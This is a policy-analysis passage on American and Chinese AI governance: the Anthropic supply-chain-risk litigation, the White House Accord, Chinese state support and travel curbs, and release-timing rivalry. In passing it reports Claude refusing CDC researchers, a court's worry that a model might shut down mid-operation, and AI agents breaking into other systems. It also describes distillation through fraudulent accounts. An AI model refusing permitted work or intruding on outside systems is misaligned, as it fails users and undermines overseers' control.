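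The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under FASCSA. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the needs of an active military conflict against "financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas's opinion referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*,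 2026).

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges did not dispute Lin's views that section 3252 requires a hostile motive and that Anthropic had none. They read FASCSA as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk, whatever the supplier's intentions. The two courts did disagree about the retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted and the D.C. Circuit rejected.

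The appeals court and Lin also gave different weight to the same incidents. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. The government also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

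In practice, the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

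#### How far the state succeeded

The dispute is the clearest case of attempted enlistment in American AI policy. Officials demanded something that Anthropic did not want to provide, other companies agreed to supply it, and the government imposed penalties on Anthropic well beyond the loss of a contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Lin called the measures an attempt to make "a public example" of the company. Such an example discourages other companies from refusing similar demands.

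But Anthropic did not give in, and the state did not use its strongest power, the Defense Production Act. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing to date. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers can afford to lose the Pentagon's business, at least if a court stops the government from frightening those customers away. A smaller company, or one that sells mainly to the military, might have accepted the terms.

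The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026 Amodei and White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a model that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. But a day after the stock market listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is broader than the two limits Lin described. He may have meant the company's standard terms, since the narrower ones came from a failed negotiation.

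China hardly featured in the government's public case. When Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on 27 February, they wrote about patriotism, troops' lives and who controls the armed forces, and neither mentioned China. Anthropic's supporters did cite the rivalry. Seventeen former officials, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, told the appeals court that excluding leading developers could weaken the United States in its competition with China, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They also warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Rivalry with China may still explain why the Pentagon wanted unrestricted AI so badly, but officials did not need that argument to punish a company.

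TechNet, CCIA and two other trade groups filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google in their own names. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google agreed to do classified work. The industry had a common interest in resisting the penalty, but each company had a stronger interest in the contracts, so competition between them made it much easier for the government to enlist them.

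### Limits on foreign users

In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension sorted users by citizenship, which matters in the race between states but not to a business looking for customers. Foreign nationals include citizens of allied countries and engineers at American companies, so such a rule reduces a developer's sales and can complicate its own research. Sorting people this way was not new, since American export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

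Capture does not easily explain a measure that shrinks a developer's market. Enlistment explains it better, to the extent that officials wanted the restriction more than Anthropic did. But Anthropic had asked for tighter controls on chips and model weights, so its policy views were fairly close to the government's. The suspension is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's label. A government that thinks a model is too valuable to share with foreigners has little reason to keep its own military from using it, unless the dispute is about who sets the terms.

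### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing.

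The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems.

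The accord is one page long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and agree on the tests with it. An evaluator that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but financial auditors answer to a regulator. Consumer law offers a partial remedy, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public and could bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have these controls.

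The accord does not address the speed of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that compete to reach very advanced AI first while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 53.6 per cent, while the common limit would lower it to 4.1 per cent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, and the 75 per cent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Gan's argument about incentives depends less on that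 number, since an audit that leaves each company free to set its pace does not reduce what it gains by going faster.

The accord is hard to describe as either companies capturing the state or the state enlisting companies. Companies accepted new duties that they would not have sought if they fully controlled policy, but the duties carry no penalties, which a state that commanded the companies would have imposed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

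### Exchange as a third reading

Companies and the government may also be trading, on terms that depend on how badly each side needs the deal and what alternatives it has. In the accord, the companies lent the president their names and promised controls that several of them already had in some form. In return they got a public commitment to self-regulation when AI agents had been breaking into other companies' systems and pressure for binding law was growing. Trump could show that he had acted on safety without slowing anyone down. Abiri similarly argues that the case for deregulation survives its weaknesses because it gives companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story.

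Exchange also describes the contracts and infrastructure policies of 2025 better than either rival account. Stargate gave Trump a large private investment to announce and gave OpenAI help with electricity. The Pentagon got competing models for small sums, and the developers got contacts and a customer they could cite to other buyers. The federal backstop offered the government no comparable return, and the White House refused it, as one would expect if the two sides were bargaining.

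An agreement that benefits both the government and the largest AI companies can still harm those excluded from the negotiations. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to settle how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Rules negotiated with the largest companies may favor those that can afford to comply, as Stigler expected from capture. Unlike in Stigler's account, the government also gets something it wants, so exposing the companies' influence would not be enough to end the arrangement.

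Of the cases here, the push for preemption fits capture best, because the companies asked for it early, wanted it more than most voters or senators did, and offered the government little in return. The campaign against Anthropic fits enlistment, as does the suspension of foreign users' access, though less certainly. Most of the other cases are exchanges, but companies making them since February 2026 have known what happened to Anthropic. A developer that now accepts "all lawful uses" may do so because it wants the contract, because it fears the consequences of refusing, or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the signature or the announcement.

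## How the Chinese state and Chinese AI companies reinforce each other

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue the government and still raise money from private investors. A Chinese developer that defied Beijing would be in a much weaker position, because the Communist Party controls the courts and the largest banks. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, within two weeks of his speech criticising them. They then spent about two years investigating and fining large internet companies. The law scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that Beijing used this campaign to push the companies towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars.

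Beijing also depends on these companies, since they and not state laboratories built most of China's leading models.

### Signals from the top

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a seminar where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and executives to comment on the government's draft annual report. On 17 February Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Liang, Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Jack Ma of Alibaba, on state television. Ma's presence suggested that the government's campaign against internet companies was over.

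Within a week of the meeting, Alibaba, which Ma co-founded, promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. Alibaba must have begun planning this before then, but Xi's approval made the investment safer to announce.

The Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi called for self-reliance, named advanced chips and basic software as weak points, and wanted AI development to focus on practical applications. He also asked for systems to give early warning of AI risks. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that in January 2026 he again urged a "whole-of-nation" approach but warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Earlier enthusiasm had left some data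 centres idle.

### Money, customers and chips

DeepSeek relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion from Liang and outside investors. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year lock-up. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was the exception. It invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

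The fund supplied only about 2 per cent of the money, while Liang put in roughly $3 billion. The fund's stake therefore served more to give the state a formal voice in DeepSeek than to finance the company. State involvement then grew in October, when several of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

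State banks lend to the industry as well. In January 2025 Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. Such financing is mostly loans, which companies must repay, so it is not comparable with grants.

The government is also paying for infrastructure. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reports that Beijing has earmarked 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, for a national network of data centres over five years. That averages $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the $725 billion that the largest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out spending by Chinese companies and because data centres cost less to build in China.

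Chinese policy puts more weight on creating customers for AI than American policy does. In August 2025 the State Council set targets under its "AI+" initiative for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials have not explained precisely how they will measure adoption, but the targets give local governments and state-owned companies a reason to buy AI. Developers can therefore expect demand that does not depend on whether each customer expects to benefit.

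Beijing also steers companies towards Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money, and Trump has said that it mostly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200. The research firm IDC estimates that Chinese chipmakers now hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

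This policy helps Huawei but can slow the companies that have to use its chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors, and that DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia's because of technical failures. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 could run on Huawei chips.

### Limits on people and models

Chinese officials have long controlled the foreign travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state-owned companies. In 2025 they advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission for any foreign travel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as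 well as their seniority.

Bloomberg reported in September that the travel limits had spread to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists to seek approval for their families' trips. 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026), published on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, links this to State Council rules that took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

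These reports come from unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unknown. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. But the limits are consistent with Beijing's public handling of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore. Beijing demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, and the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country.

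The limits on travel help Chinese developers keep researchers who might otherwise leave for American rivals. But they may also lead ambitious engineers to emigrate earlier in their careers, and they give Chinese researchers abroad less reason to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that moves back to China might now be "one way journeys".

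Beijing may also restrict foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Officials discussed the idea with Alibaba and other companies in mid-2026, according to The Business Times, but the talks were at an early stage. The companies would lose foreign users under such a rule, which would resemble the American suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

### How companies use American restrictions

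In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that the American ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. He also said China could not remain a follower in AI forever. Ren Zhengfei, whose company has been under American sanctions since 2019, told Xi at the February 2025 meeting that he worried less than before about China's lack of chips and operating systems. That June, People's Daily, the party's newspaper, ran a front-page interview in which Ren said there was no need to worry about chips.

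American companies mostly used the China argument to ask for lighter rules, whereas Chinese companies cite American restrictions mainly to show that China needs their products. Chinese companies seldom criticise government policy in public. The argument about restrictions is especially useful to chipmakers. The United States put the chip designer Moore Threads on its export blacklist in 2023, which cut the company off from foreign suppliers but also made it a symbol of self-reliance. When Moore Threads listed in Shanghai in December 2025, it raised 8 billion yuan, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day.

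The gains are less clear for companies that build models. A developer that praises self-reliance may win state investment and contracts, but it will find it harder to ask permission to buy better foreign chips. Alibaba has interests on both sides, since it designs chips and needs large numbers of them for its cloud business.

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to hurry, even without encouragement from the state. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said they "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry American companies. She also cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models.

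### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final version, dated July, was much milder.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public in China | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
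| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties under existing laws |
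| Issuing bodies | The internet regulator | Seven agencies, including those for economic planning, science and industry |

There is good evidence that officials changed the rules partly to help industry. The final text commits the government to giving development and security equal weight and encourages innovation in chips and software. Agencies responsible for growth issued it jointly with the regulator. On 28 April, between the draft and the final text, the Politburo had told officials to value the development of "general artificial intelligence", foster innovation and guard against risks. The party and the State Council published 31 measures to support private companies in the same month as the final rules.

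But some of the changes would have made sense even if officials had not wanted to help industry. No developer can guarantee that a language model's output is true, so a regulator that wanted enforceable rules would have dropped that requirement. Officials also kept the content rules and the security assessments, which mattered most to the party.

There is less evidence that companies persuaded the government or that rivalry with the United States was the reason. The regulator invited comments until 10 May 2023 but did not publish them, so nobody can compare the companies' requests with the final text, as researchers did with the American Action Plan. The rules do not mention the United States. Rivalry and China's slow recovery from the pandemic are both plausible motives. When the draft appeared, American chip controls were six months old and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind.

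### Is China racing to AGI?

A country can seek self-reliance without trying to be the first to build AGI. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods were probably inadequate for reaching it. The government was promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

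The Wire China article also cites a 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection, which could mean less state control over them. The later travel limits suggest that Beijing has loosened its control over business in general more than over frontier AI.

Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China was not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quoted another of Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers, which describes the story of such a race as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also noted that neither country had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That is still true, but the limits on families' travel and the talks about foreign access to models have moved China some way in that direction.

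Several Chinese companies name AGI as their goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and in September he called superintelligence the eventual aim. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was pursuing AGI. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* reports that he put it ahead of short-term profit.

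A company may talk about AGI to attract researchers and capital, and the government may not share its goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing mainly about the government, so Wu's statements do not refute their argument. The DeepSeek case is harder to dismiss, because a state fund bought voting shares in a company whose founder had told investors that AGI was his priority. But the fund may have wanted a share in China's best-known AI start-up regardless of its founder's ambitions.

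Official documents are also ambiguous. The Politburo's April 2023 statement used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is the usual translation of AGI but can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. An American reader could take the statement as proof of a race to AGI even if Chinese officials meant only that the country needed its own ChatGPT.

Amadori and colleagues mention other signs of government interest, including 1 trillion yuan of public investment in AI and robotics and the warnings against travel to the United States. Both could reflect a race to AGI, but they could also reflect ordinary industrial policy and fear of losing trade secrets.

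OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May, far more than DeepSeek's $7.4 billion. The low Chinese spending could mean that China does not want to race or that it cannot. A Beijing analyst quoted by Outlook Business said that a company unable to buy the best American chips has no reason to match American computing budgets. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, likewise identifies advanced chips and memory as the main limit on China's computing power. If the chip shortage is the reason, China might start racing once its own factories catch up.

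### How the story could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now. American officials who believe they are in a race tighten export controls and speed up their own developers. Chinese leaders see this as an attempt to hold their country back, so they put more money into chips, keep researchers at home and consider closing their models to foreigners. Americans then cite these measures as proof that China was racing all along, and each government can believe that it is only responding to the other.

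Parts of this have already happened, though security officials might have wanted the travel limits anyway. China has not, at least in public, taken the later steps of setting a date for AGI or merging its developers' computing power into a single project.

American misreadings of Chinese policy could speed up the process. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, frequently because they read policy documents as descriptions of what China can do. A State Council target may be meant to spur provincial officials, but people in Washington can take it as a sign that China is about to overtake the United States.

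In public, however, Xi has called for restraint. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control. ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was criticizing American export controls as well, and he had diplomatic reasons to present China as the more open power. Thorbecke reports that Xi has raised human control with Trump too, so it is more than a conference slogan, but this does not show what he would give up for it.

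Outsiders cannot determine what Chinese leaders intend, because the Politburo does not publish its debates. State media release edited summaries of its meetings that often omit who disagreed. Nobody outside the government knows whether Xi believes that AGI is near, whether founders influenced him at the February 2025 meeting, or what the armed forces spend on frontier AI. In the United States, lawsuits made Pentagon contracts and Anthropic's emails with officials public. Chinese journalists and companies have no comparable way to force disclosure.

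The lack of a public AGI programme in China is therefore weaker evidence that none exists or is planned than it would be in the United States. A programme on the scale of American spending would be hard to hide for long, since it would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of well-known researchers. But a decision to begin one could stay secret for months.

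## How American and Chinese model releases answer each other

Model releases have exact dates, so it is easier to check who responded to whom. The best-known exchange began in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, although R1 was itself partly a response. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese companies scrambled to release their own models after two shocks in late 2022, the American chip controls in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November.

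### The R1 cycle

The table separates the steps that someone involved linked to DeepSeek from those that merely came soon after R1.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights | Start of the cycle |
| 23 January | Altman says free ChatGPT users will get o3-mini, a reasoning model | Close in time |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses about $590 billion in market value | Press reports blamed DeepSeek |
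| 27 January | Trump calls DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry | Stated by Trump |
| 27 January | Altman promises to bring some releases forward | Stated by Altman |
| 28 January | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba compared it with DeepSeek's V3 |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Close in time, but planned before R1 |
| 13 March | OpenAI cites R1 in its letter to the White House | Stated by OpenAI |
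| 31 March | OpenAI announces an open-weight model | Partly acknowledged |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases the open-weight gpt-oss models | Partly acknowledged |

Investors reacted a week after the release, once DeepSeek's app had become the most popular free app in Apple's store. Nvidia's shares closed 17 per cent lower on 27 January. Baystreet.ca's *Nvidia's Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion* calls this the largest one-day loss of market value in US history and reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.07 per cent. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* puts Nvidia's loss slightly higher. Nvidia, which supplies DeepSeek's rivals, lost the most because investors feared that developers could now build strong models with fewer and cheaper chips.

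Altman replied in a post that night that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. This is the clearest case of an American developer saying that a Chinese model had changed its release schedule.

OpenAI's next releases do not show the change. It launched o3-mini four days later, but that was on schedule. In December it had said the model would arrive around the end of January, with the full o3 to follow shortly after, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that o3-mini was finished and would launch in a couple of weeks, as NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* reported. The full o3 did not appear until 16 April, eleven weeks after o3-mini. OpenAI may have brought other products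 forward. The decision to give free users a reasoning model may also have been a response, since R1 was free, but Altman did not say so.

OpenAI's move towards open weights had several causes. Asked on Reddit on 31 January about publishing more research, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority. Asked separately about DeepSeek, he said OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). He linked DeepSeek to the smaller lead, but not directly to the change of strategy. People in the industry told Fortune (2025) that business customers also wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found a fully closed approach harder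 to justify as competitors caught up.

OpenAI's open-weight models took more than six months to arrive, and the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, only matched R1. In one edition of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, the research group Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 139.6 and the original R1 at 139.3. Eleven days before gpt-oss came out, Alibaba had released an open-weight Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. The margins of error for the Qwen3 model and gpt-oss-120b overlap slightly, but OpenAI had not retaken the lead in open models.

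American officials responded to DeepSeek sooner and more directly than American companies did through changes to their products. Trump and his adviser David Sacks both cited DeepSeek, and in April 2025 the House select committee on China published a report in which it accused the company of evading chip controls and copying American models, and asked for tighter controls.

DeepSeek's success put pressure on its Chinese competitors. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, but in February 2025 the company said it would publish the weights of its next ERNIE model from 30 June. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu all released open-weight models by August. The Decoder reports that by September, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face (versions that developers adapt by further training) were based on Chinese models.

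### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published that September, DeepSeek said it had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

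In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to free-ride on American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

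If Anthropic is right, MiniMax answered an American release within a day by starting to copy it. Each stronger American model would then help its Chinese competitors. But the figures come from Anthropic alone, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Anthropic also used the accusation to support chip controls, a policy it already favoured.

Amodei repeated the call for stronger measures against distillation in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. The Chinese replies mostly attacked his motives. Researchers quoted in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-controlled Global Times, said American companies wanted to keep their commercial and technological advantage. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".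 Neither reply addressed whether Chinese companies had distilled American models.

### The rounds of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Nobody can train a frontier model in a day, so DeepSeek could at most have chosen the release date in response. Even that is doubtful, because Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released a leading model or a preview of one between 16 and 24 April, according to Epoch AI's list. V4 Pro scored 149.7, compared with 158.6 for GPT-5.5. It also scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, so DeepSeek had at least as much reason to watch its Chinese rivals as OpenAI.

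Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 three days later, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The food-delivery company Meituan introduced a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that summer, which it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" when American chip controls began. If Meituan's claim is accurate, the model is a response to American policy more than to any American release.

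Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August, 25 days after Kimi K3 came out. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg asked at the time for lower American barriers to open models. In April, Meta had released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Meta could have decided to open Muse Glimmer after seeing Kimi K3, but it is unlikely to have developed the model in 25 days. Zuckerberg's general argument about competing with China does not show that Kimi K3 prompted the release.

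By September, companies in both countries were releasing models quickly. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models that month from ten leading Chinese companies, according to NDTV, which itself counted at least 10 to 12 from the main American developers. The larger Chinese total does not show that Chinese developers were moving faster. The two counts are not comparable, because the American one includes variants and specialised versions, and they cover different numbers of companies. NDTV named five American developers, so its count implies an average of at least two models each, compared with 1.6 for each Chinese company.

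### Whose release a leading American company must answer first

Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to September 2026 came from an American company. OpenAI's o1 took first place on 17 December 2024 and held it for 98 days, throughout the reaction to DeepSeek's R1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in March 2025 but caused no comparable alarm in Washington.

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, the researchers took the best Chinese model and calculated how long ago the best American model had last been no better than it, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

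The lead among American models changes much faster. Epoch AI counted 17 successive leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, which held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about four new leaders appear in the seven months a Chinese developer needs to catch up, so a leading American model will usually lose its place to another American model long before a Chinese one matches it.

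The 17 changes overstate the rivalry between companies, because Epoch AI counts models and treats any increase in score as a new lead. The dates show that OpenAI ended three of the six longest leads by replacing its own model:

- o1 replaced o1-mini.
- GPT-5 replaced o3-pro.
- GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

Google and Anthropic each ended one of OpenAI's leads, and OpenAI ended one of Anthropic's. American companies also sometimes release models at almost the same time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February 2026 and scored within half a point of each other.

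This is good evidence that in the race to build the most capable model, American companies have to respond to each other first. China could still have an effect, since a company might speed up because it or its investors expect a Chinese rival to catch up next year. The index also measures only test performance, and Qian argues that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock" and suspect that China has advantages that tests miss. Politicians who think this way will react more strongly to a Chinese model in second place than to an American one in first.

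### Why price and open weights are different

Many customers do not need the most capable model. A company that wants to sort emails or write routine code will look for the cheapest model that does the job. Open weights push prices down because any hosting company can offer the same model. The developer of a closed model can lose business to an open model that is months behind its best one.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or about eight points on its index. It had earlier estimated three months. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not, so it is hard to tell whether American companies are responding to Chinese competition or to open-weight competition from any country.

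The gap is much smaller among cheaper models. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, well below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 but between two smaller American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini (149.0) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (154.9). American companies that sell such models therefore compete with Chinese models of similar quality.

At one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies supplied all of the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, according to Fortune. This overstates their share of the market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices and leaves out those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) reports a broader estimate by Nikkei, which put Chinese generative AI at about 15 per cent of the global market in November 2025,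 up from around 1 per cent a year earlier.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, but if it is roughly right, R1 affected American companies mainly through investors and politicians, and the Chinese models of 2026 are the first to threaten their sales.

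Public test scores may make open models look less far behind than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, but not on private ones. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

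### How to separate reaction from coincidence

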